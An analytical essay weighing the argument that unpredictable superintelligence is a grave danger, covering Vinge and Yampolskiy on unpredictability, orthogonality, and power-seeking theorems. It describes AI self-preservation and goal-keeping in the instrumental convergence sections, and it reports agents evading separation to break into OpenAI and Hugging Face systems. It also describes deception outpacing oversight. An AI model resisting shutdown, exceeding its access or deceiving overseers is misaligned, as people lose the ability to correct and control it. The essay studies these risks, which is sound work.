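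Chance and hidden information make even the outcome harder to predict. Suppose the better of two card players wins 55% of hands. She has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 hands, and about a 99.9% chance over 1,001. Skill decides the result more reliably over many attempts, so an agent that has to succeed the first time also needs luck. A superintelligence's victory in one decisive conflict would therefore be less certain than a chess engine's victory in a game, though a capable agent might wait for favourable conditions or find a way to compete in many small contests instead.

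The Elo formula also depends on a record of past games. A character in a short story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) explains that a rating gap sums up many small differences in skill that mostly favour the same player, weighted by the positions that usually arise between the two. In unusual positions the gap could be wider or narrower. No superintelligence has yet competed with humanity at anything, so nobody knows the value of Δ, and it might be quite different for persuasion than for biology or war. The chess example supports the claim that a vastly more capable opponent would win, but showing that a particular system is vastly more capable at the things that matter requires separate evidence.

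### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's reasoning into a proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, they could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions this way.

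The proof assumes that the person works unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", because anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running it. A reader of that entry objected that a person with enough time could do the program's calculations with pencil and paper. Developers have copies of their AI systems and can watch what the systems do in tests. But this helps only with situations the testers can reproduce, and testing a dangerous enough system may itself be dangerous.

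Yampolskiy's argument also applies only to fields where a more intelligent agent can do better than a person. A superintelligence can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategies, and the Arbital entry limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Yampolskiy also treats intelligence as a single scale, so that anyone who could predict a system's decisions in one field would be its equal in general. But predicting everything a superintelligence would do in a small, well-understood field would not make an expert as intelligent as the superintelligence.

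Even if one grants all this, the proof establishes only that a person cannot predict every decision, meaning that they will fail to predict at least one. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. This doesn't follow from the proof, because it can be possible to guarantee something about an agent's behaviour without predicting exactly what the agent will do. A programmer can prove that a chess engine will never make an illegal move without knowing which legal move it will choose. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But designers don't have to deal with every possible program. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff suggest that people could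 select among possible consequences by selecting among possible designs. Nobody knows whether a design that allows such proofs could also produce a superintelligence, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for the large neural networks in use today.

### The replies to Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from about a dozen writers. Several of them, including Hanson, thought the opaque wall was an exaggeration. Vinge had compared people's understanding of posthuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand humans because they apparently cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. He thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it usually does, with no sharp limit.

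In a 1993 paper, Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. People disagree about whether there is a step above humans like the one from dogs to humans. If there is, people might not understand a superintelligence's reasons even if it explained them. They might still predict some results, as a dog can learn to expect the vet without understanding medicine. But the dog learns this only after a few visits, and people would have no earlier experience with a superintelligence.

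Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge at the time. He wrote in Hanson's collection that evolution, large-scale physics and game theory would stop being reliable guides after the singularity. Ten years later, he used the example of a drive to the airport to explain how people can foresee what an agent will achieve.

The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. In a part of his reply that Yampolskiy reproduces, Nielsen proposed first excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. People can often do this before they know anything about the technology. In 1982, for example, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles known since the 1920s. A superintelligence might discover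 that present physics is wrong, but this would help it only if the error were in a law that limits what it can do.

Physical laws reliably rule out some things a more intelligent agent might do, such as travelling faster than light, but they leave open whether humanity flourishes or goes extinct.

Bostrom made bolder predictions. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought that a superintelligence's creators could influence its values, and that its technology would let it shape the world to fit those values. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and predict that the world will settle into whatever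 state best satisfies one of them. He admitted that it might still be hard to work out what that state would look like.

The list of goals to consider is short only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that the machine might accidentally end up with other values, but said that this would take a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, forecasters also have to consider the far larger number of goals that nobody chose.

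He also saw an awkward consequence of the strong unknowability claim. If the claim is true, people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, so they have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Vinge evidently didn't go that far. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought people were free to set initial conditions that would make it less harmful, although they might not know which change was the right one.

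### Limits on the machine's own foresight

A superintelligence would face some of the same limits as the people trying to predict it. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates one of them with a pinball bouncing between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks, so nobody can forecast the path any further. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

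A pinball player with flippers doesn't need such a forecast, because she can watch the ball and react. Chaos is a serious obstacle for an agent that must commit to a long plan in advance, but a much smaller one for an agent that can keep correcting its course, as the driver and the thermostat do. How much chaos would hamper a superintelligence depends on how often it can see the results of its actions and act again.

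Even a very fast mind has to wait for the results of its experiments. Max More, another contributor to Hanson's collection, argued that a superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. He expected a surge of progress instead of a singularity. This is a good objection to Vinge's "day or two", but a weaker one if the machine has years to act.

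*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a superintelligence could not simply calculate how other agents will respond to it. Its presence would create new situations for which there would be no data, so it would face unknown unknowns too, some of them its own doing. People who expected it to predict their behaviour might change that behaviour. And the number of ways many agents can act together grows too fast for any tractable approximation. These obstacles are greatest when the other agents can notice what it is doing and adapt in time, which people may not manage if it works much faster than they do.

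If neither people nor a superintelligence can foresee what its actions will set off, its success is less certain, which is reassuring if it is attempting something harmful. But the future is then harder to predict than it would be if the superintelligence were reliably competent, because people who know its goal have less reason to expect it to achieve that goal.

Some large-scale features may still be predictable. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on computer models whose detailed behaviour can be learned only by running them. They found that simpler models could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these models. Physicists likewise calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Human survival may not be a large-scale feature, because it could depend on a detail of the machine's goal, and Bostrom's expanding sphere would look much the same from outside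 whether or not it still contained people.

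## Whether unpredictable means dangerous

P4 is the premise that systems so powerful and so unpredictable are a grave danger. Unpredictability alone can't establish this. The passenger on his way to the airport doesn't know which way the car will turn, but he isn't afraid, because he knows where his friend is taking him. If he didn't know the destination either, he might end up somewhere terrible or wonderful, and his ignorance would give him no reason to expect one more than the other.

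### Rescue and ruin

The symmetry objection applies the same point to superintelligence. If nobody can know what happens after an intelligence explosion, we can't rule out rescue any more than ruin. An essay opposing a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, published in the online magazine Persuasion in July 2026, takes this further. Its author suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual argument, and says this makes it much more plausible. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help develop a vaccine against that virus, or even one that works against all such threats. The author adds that AI might also help prevent asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation.

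The symmetry objection is a good answer to anyone who argues from ignorance alone, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. If rescue and ruin were equally likely, the chance of ruin would be more than high enough for P4.

The essay's claim that rescue is more plausible is itself a prediction, so it needs evidence. Its examples are all jobs that people might give an AI system, assuming it does what it is told. But Good and Vinge were worried about a machine that was no longer humanity's tool. Even among tools, a virus has an advantage over a vaccine, because an attacker has to release a virus only once, whereas defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people before the disease reaches them.

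To show that an unpredictable outcome is dangerous, the argument needs a reason to think disaster is more likely than benefit. Three further claims would supply one: the system will have goals that conflict with human survival, it will have enough power to act on them, and few possible states of the world suit human life.

The claim about possible states is the easiest to defend because it depends on facts about people, not machines. People need air, water, food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Suppose their survival depends on 20 such conditions, and a machine that takes no account of people has a 90% chance of leaving each one within bounds. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is only about 12%. The figures are invented, but they show how a machine could kill people without trying to. However, the world already suits human life, so a machine that changes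 little will leave people alive, whatever its goals.

Unpredictable is also different from random. Nobody can predict the temperature in London at noon a year from now, but it won't be 60°C. Anyone who treats the future after an intelligence explosion as a random draw from all possible states assumes a lot about it. Developers choose what to train their systems on and which ones to release, so the outcome is not obviously random.

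The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who discuss existential threats from AI build chains of abstract reasoning and throw in "one dubious assumption after another". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him with some sympathy. He has a point about the arithmetic. If each of the three claims has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. But an argument depends on its assumptions whether or not it states them, and stating them at least lets critics test them.

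### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The case for conflicting goals usually starts from what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) illustrates it with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Such a machine might understand that people find its goal absurd and still have no reason to change it.

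The thesis implies that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it. But it is only a claim about what is possible, and a superintelligence that wants people to flourish is just as possible as one that wants paperclips. Gallow mentions two further doubts, which he sets aside for the sake of argument. A machine might do its work without wanting anything, as most technology does. And a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else in particular.

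Instrumental convergence makes ruin the more likely outcome. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as means that agents with different goals would share. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible would calculate more with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. People might switch it off, and they are also made of matter that it could turn into computers, so the machine would be in conflict with humanity even though its goal has nothing to do with humanity. The journalist Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that people who fear extinction have long argued that it would not take malice.

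Some goals give a machine no reason to seek advanced technology or hoard resources. Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Acquiring these things would delay the milk. He also notes that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue, a distinction people often miss. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

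*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and finds the existing ones inadequate. If anything that raises the chance of success counts as promoting a goal, then a private army promotes the delivery of milk, since it would deal with any robbers on the way. Bostrom's thesis is alarming only if a machine with the goal of delivering milk would actually raise the army.

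### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced these informal examples with theorems. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Turner and colleagues worked out which actions are optimal for most of the goals an agent could have, without assuming a particular reward function.

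An agent at a fork can go left to a single room or right to a hall with three rooms. It will stay permanently in the room it chooses, and it cares only about its reward there. Its goal could rank the four rooms in 24 ways, and the left-hand room comes first in six of them. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of the possible goals, because three of the four rooms are on that side.

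The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, exchanging the reward of the left-hand room with that of a particular room on the right makes going right strictly better. So each reward function that favours left has a counterpart that favours right, and those that favour left can never be a majority.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the best result the agent can get, averaged over many reward functions. If each room's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach one room gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two rooms averages 0.67, and one that can choose among three averages 0.75.

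Shutdown is like the room on the left, because a switched-off agent can't go anywhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck with a "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other situations. If there were 1,000 other places to end up, each as likely as shutdown to be the best, shutdown would be optimal for only one goal in 1,001. Most of these goals have nothing to do with Pac-Man's scoring. The agent needs no survival instinct to avoid the ghost, which is how Turner and colleagues answer the charge that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating AI as if it were human.

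The results depend on some strong assumptions:

- The agent knows exactly how its world works and can see all of it.
- It never makes a mistake in choosing the best policy.
- In the shutdown result, it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next moment has no use for keeping options open.
- "Most goals" means most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states, with every way counting equally.

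How we count goals matters most for P4. Developers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. They only conjecture that such machines would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they have no formal account of when an agent's search for power takes power from others.

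The best strategy also doesn't always give an agent the most power. In one of their examples, one path leads to three possible end states, and a more direct path leads to only two of them. The first path gives the agent more power. But when rewards are random, the direct path can reach the best end state in two cases out of three, and in those cases the agent does better to take it.

Later work relaxed the assumption that agents choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems to any decision-making method that someone can point at different outcomes by changing a setting, including every method based on expected utility. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were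 trained on". That condition is significant, because a system that has only learned habits that earned reward in training might not look for new ways to earn more.

### Gallow's reply

Gallow asks what you could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent, if you knew nothing about her desires. He treats those desires as a random sample from all possible ones, so you have no reason to think she will like one possible world more than another. She is as likely to like a world more than you expect as she is to like it less, and learning how much she likes one world tells you nothing about the rest. He also lets her care about what she does, not just how things turn out. For example, she might want to calculate π and not want to spend time getting rid of humanity.

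On these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. If she can either keep calculating or use humanity's atoms for something else, instrumental rationality doesn't make either choice more likely. Gallow also proves that with n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being her choice, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

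This is less reassuring than it may sound, because a 50% chance of extermination would be appalling. But the figure depends entirely on how many other acts are available. If Sia has 20 acts available, the guaranteed minimum probability for each falls to about one in half a million. Gallow's result removes a reason to expect the worst, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect anything better.

He does find three biases in Sia's choices. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources or intelligence leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may even find its own future choices harder to predict.

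Sia would also lean towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for 30 days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in 30 chance of being her favourite, so she will almost certainly wait. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this, but he points out that keeping choices open isn't the same as staying alive. Imagine that Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with the same choice again each time she survives, for up to ten rounds. There are 11 possible plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play the first round.

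Finally, she would lean towards keeping her present desires. In Gallow's example she can keep them and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. If how much she likes each of the three possible results comes from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three, because that gives her two chances of the best result instead of one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires this, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to pursue it. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but a forecaster wants to know what the agent will do. An agent deciding whether to change its goals still has the old ones and will presumably judge the change by them.

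Gallow warns that a more likely outcome can still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that researchers would learn more by studying what AI systems actually want, if they want anything.

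Gallow's argument shows how much must still be established before the theorems apply to humanity, though it doesn't refute them. The theorems describe what happens when one option leaves far more choices open than another, so getting rid of people would have to be an option of that kind. Gallow doubts that it is, partly because other agents force decisions on you, so a world without people might offer fewer choices. The benefits to the machine would also have to outweigh the drawbacks. He rejects the reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence, because a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what Sia wants. He seems right about time and effort, but less so about the risk of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever its goal. Convergence is therefore a more serious worry the more the machine's power exceeds that of the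 people who might resist it.

### The consistency problem

Instrumental convergence is a prediction about superintelligent systems, so anyone who uses it to defend P4 can't also hold the strong form of P3, that the future after an intelligence explosion is absolutely unpredictable. If people can know nothing about that future, they can't know that machines will seek resources or resist shutdown. Defenders of P4 could drop the prediction, but then they would have no answer to the symmetry objection.

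Bostrom doesn't hold the strong form, but Gallow sees a milder version of the problem in his work, which recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. If people shouldn't assume that an alien mind wants what they want, they should also be careful about assuming that it will find the same things burdensome or worth the trouble.

Broad tendencies can be predictable even when details are not. Under Vingean uncertainty, for example, we can't predict an agent's moves but are confident that it will succeed. An insurance company can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will. Turner and colleagues similarly work out which path most agents would take at a fork, without knowing what any particular agent wants.

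But the insurance company has records of past fires, and the theorems assume a complete map of the agent's world. Nobody has either for superintelligence. A machine might find a way to its goal that requires far fewer resources than people suppose, just as an air conditioner cools a room without a cold river. Forecasters can protect themselves with a vaguer prediction, such as that the machine will seek whatever helps it achieve its goals. But Gallow shows that if "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then power is useful to every agent by definition, which doesn't help predict what an agent will do to people.

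The reply succeeds for a modest version of P3, in which people can't predict a superintelligence's actions or be sure of its final goal, but can make rough forecasts about some of the means it would use. This is close to Vinge's 2005 position that the future becomes less predictable. The reply is incompatible with the idea of an opaque wall, because anyone who predicts resource-seeking is claiming to know something about what lies beyond it.

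With P3 in this form, P4 has to get most of its support from the claims about goals and power. Unpredictability still makes a machine with harmful goals harder to stop, because people can't block a move they don't foresee. But it would be little cause for worry in a machine that wanted people to flourish and understood how to help them. A tendency to seek resources isn't a harm pathway either, because it gives the machine a reason for conflict with people but doesn't explain how the conflict would go.

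### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker argued over several of these points with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and instead published an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, and Alexander answered with another letter.

Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. The *Persuasion* essay goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty. It notes that a machine can pass the bar exam without being fit to practise law.

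Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs no deeper philosophical claim. If each generation improves on the last, he argued, AI will eventually pass human ability, even in the things it is relatively bad at. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given benchmark. He also cited *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine could be larger than a human because things can be tall, wide or heavy in different ways, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure.

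Alexander has the stronger argument on P2. An AI can be superintelligent without a single measure of its intelligence if it is better than people at nearly everything. Pinker also has a poor record of predicting AI progress. Alexander quotes him doubting in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially, and according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. But the 80% figure comes from benchmarks, and the claim about power concerns abilities such as outmanoeuvring governments, for which there is no benchmark. Those abilities may well improve along with the rest, but the correlation among test scores is only indirect evidence that they will.

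Pinker argued that doomsday scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He had made the same point in 2022, when he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis.

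The orthogonality thesis partly supports Pinker. If intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, it doesn't entail a love of power. But he is wrong to suppose that his opponents' argument requires it to. The machine that calculates π would seek computers because they produce digits, and would give them up if something else produced more. Gallow's argument that the drawbacks of seeking power often outweigh the benefits is a better defense of Pinker's conclusion.

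Pinker's remaining point, like Benthall's, was that no system can know more about the world than it learns from observation and experiment. This is a sound objection to omniscience, which P4 doesn't require. Limits on observation would slow a machine that needed new discoveries to do harm, but would matter much less if existing knowledge were enough. Pinker seems to accept that it sometimes is. *IT之家* reports that he takes seriously bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

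### Intelligence and techne

An agent also needs more than intelligence to get its way. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. Techne has grown enormously over history, although human intelligence has changed little. A person today is probably no more intelligent than an ancestor of 10,000 years ago, but can cross an ocean in an afternoon because other people have built aircraft and airports.

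The claim about power is a claim about techne. A superintelligence on an isolated computer would have very little techne, however well it reasoned. Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. A machine whose techne was catching up with ours would therefore overtake people one by one over a long period. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that human organisations could keep such machines under control.

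How long that period lasts also depends on how fast the machine improves. Suppose the most capable people have a thousand times as much techne as the least capable. A machine's techne would have to double about ten times to get from the bottom of the range to the top, which would take ten years if it doubled every year but ten months if it doubled every month. The wide range of human techne makes the transition longer, but can't by itself rule out an explosion.

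Machines also don't have to build up techne from nothing. Developers already connect AI agents to the internet and to the software people use, so the agents start with much of what humanity has accumulated. Singal recounts an incident in July 2026 involving a swarm of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found ways to communicate, coordinated in ways the company had not anticipated, and broke into both OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These agents were not superintelligent, and one incident is weak evidence of what most goals would lead a machine to do. But it does count against Jebari and Lundborg's confidence in human organisations, since OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face contacted it.

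## The demand for a mechanism and the replies to it

People who complain that the argument lacks a mechanism want different things. Some would be content to know what kind of weapon a machine might use, while others want equations and data. More ordinary fears, such as the fear that a clever employee will ruin a bank, can also be more or less fully worked out.

| Level | What someone has described | The employee and the bank |
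|---|---|---|
| 1 | A capable agent | She is cleverer than her managers |
| 2 | A motive | She has large gambling debts |
| 3 | A channel of harm | She could send the bank's money abroad |
| 4 | Ordered steps with their obstacles | She learns a colleague's password, opens an account in a false name, and keeps each transfer below the amount that needs a second signature |
| 5 | A model with testable predictions | An estimate of how much banks with particular controls lose to fraud, which auditors can compare with past losses |

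Each level includes everything above it. A manager who knows only that the employee is clever and in debt can watch or dismiss her. If he knows the channel, he can tighten the rules for transfers, and if he knows the steps, he can see which rule to tighten.

The argument from P1 to P4 describes only a capable agent, and instrumental convergence adds a motive. Many public warnings are just as brief. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts, quoted in an October 2026 essay in Prospect, name an agent and an outcome but don't explain how one would lead to the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson includes a motive when he summarizes Yudkowsky's warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky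 and Nate Soares. He writes that an AI might kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". Aaronson was compressing decades of writing into a sentence, so the lack of detail is his choice.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control in three stages: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. The second stage provides a channel for the harm, but the model leaves out how the AI would get a laboratory, who might notice, and how the weapons would reach people in remote places.

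### What the critics conclude

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model of AI existential risk with testable predictions. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. He added that anyone can look at the models for COVID and climate change, decide whether they like them, and check them against data.

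Cowen did not conclude that there is no danger. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces the show's summary of his view, which is that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a far from certain risk. Inferring safety from ignorance would go further, and it is the fallacy Alexander accuses Cowen of in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

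Several people responded to the challenge. One sent Cowen a simple simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with people's wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. According to its creator, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another pointed to a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires a series of conditions to all hold. A third thought any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge" while so little is known about future AI.

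Cowen asked for a model and a test of it, and only the test has to wait for data. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that people also lack precedents for a novel government programme or a new kind of business, though it considers AI much harder to forecast. A model like Carlsmith's at least lets critics see the assumptions, which Cowen also wanted. But its inputs are judgements, and a critic who disagrees with them can't appeal to a record of past catastrophes. People can try to measure the parameters in the growth equation for AI software, but the equation predicts only how fast the software improves, not what it does to people.

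The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and this control to make up a growing share of human work. On their view, the lack of a known pathway from superintelligence to catastrophe is unsurprising, because nobody has properly described superintelligence.

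They also think it is too early to act. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they argue that safety laws passed now against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would aim at the wrong targets. The computer scientist Michael Littman made a similar point in a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He compared designing specific defences against this "amorphous threat" to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

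AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible and the claim that people can set apart a class of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, since a system could be better than people at nearly everything even if intelligence is not a single quantity. The objection about targets is better, because a government can't require a particular safeguard until someone says what it should guard against. But this is a reason to doubt particular safeguards, and the danger could be just as great if nobody knew how to legislate against it.

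The Prospect essay objects to the framing of the debate and says little about the numbers. It argues that AI companies have shaped the debate by exploiting a long tradition of stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, and by promoting a myth of geniuses whose technology nobody else can understand. It accepts that AI carries real risks, including disinformation, lost jobs and perhaps help with bioweapons, but notes that none of these requires a machine that wipes out humanity. It quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who warns that regulating for "a future fantasy" distracts from governing present technology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this type of objection the Distraction Argument.

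If the essay is right about where the fear comes from, that would explain why people can believe in the danger without identifying a pathway to it, but it wouldn't show that they are mistaken. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to profit from the idea, Turing expected machines to take control.

The essay's complaint about experts is stronger. When an expert gives a probability without the steps behind it, outsiders have nothing to check and can only decide whether to trust the expert, based on what the expert knows and stands to gain. Prospect describes an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". The presenter said "Wow", and it's hard to see what else she could have said without any steps to ask him about.

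### When a missing pathway is evidence

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have found it if it were there. If you look round your kitchen and don't see an elephant, you can be sure there isn't one, but you have learned very little about whether there is an ant, because you could easily have missed it.

The same reasoning applies to a harm pathway. People have already suggested plenty of channels, so "pathway" here means ordered steps that survive criticism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is a grave danger. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody would have found a pathway by now if the danger is real, and a 95% chance if it isn't. The second figure is below 100% because people sometimes tell a convincing story about a danger that doesn't exist.

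Now imagine 1,000 cases like this. The danger is real in 100 of them, and in 80 of those nobody finds a pathway. It is unreal in 900, and in 855 of those nobody finds one. That makes 935 cases without a pathway, and the danger is real in 80 of them, or 8.6%. With D for a real danger and N for no pathway, the calculation is

P(D|N) = P(N|D)·P(D) / [P(N|D)·P(D) + P(N|not D)·P(not D)] = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855) ≈ 8.6%

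So the missing pathway lowers her estimate only from 10% to 8.6%. Someone else may think a real pathway would be much easier to find, with only a 30% chance that everyone would have missed it. His estimate falls to 0.03/0.885, or 3.4%. They both started from 10% and agree that nobody has found a pathway, but they disagree about how easy a real one would be to find.

A defender who says that a missing pathway isn't evidence either way can't later present a new scenario as strong support. If people are equally likely to come up with a convincing pathway whether or not the danger is real, then finding one isn't evidence either. On the 80% figure, by contrast, a convincing pathway would raise the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 31%, because people would find one in 20 of the 100 dangerous cases and only 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

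The figures also depend on how hard people have looked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that discussions of sudden loss of control usually focus on preventing superintelligence or aligning it with human preferences, with less effort put into concrete scenarios and risk models. Much of the 20 years of discussion may therefore not have been spent searching for such scenarios.

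### Why a real pathway might stay hidden

Defenders of the argument give four main reasons why people might not find or publish a pathway even if the danger is real. The most familiar is that a weaker chess player can't list a stronger player's moves. Nielsen (2023) makes a version of this point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that any pathway people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

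This explains why nobody can describe the route a superintelligence would take. But critics ask only for one route that would work. To show that a brilliant fraudster could steal from his bank, a manager needs to describe only one theft that would succeed, even if the fraudster would choose another. A route simple enough for people to describe would be more worrying, because many other agents could take it as well as a superintelligence.

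A better version of the reply is that people usually block the routes they know about. Once the manager works out how an employee could rob the bank, he changes the rules, so the routes still open are mostly ones nobody has thought of. Nielsen makes a related point about warnings. If someone had proved around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Because people block known routes, a real route that is still open is harder to find. That does not justify leaving out the motive or the channel, which the manager can name without knowing how the theft would happen.

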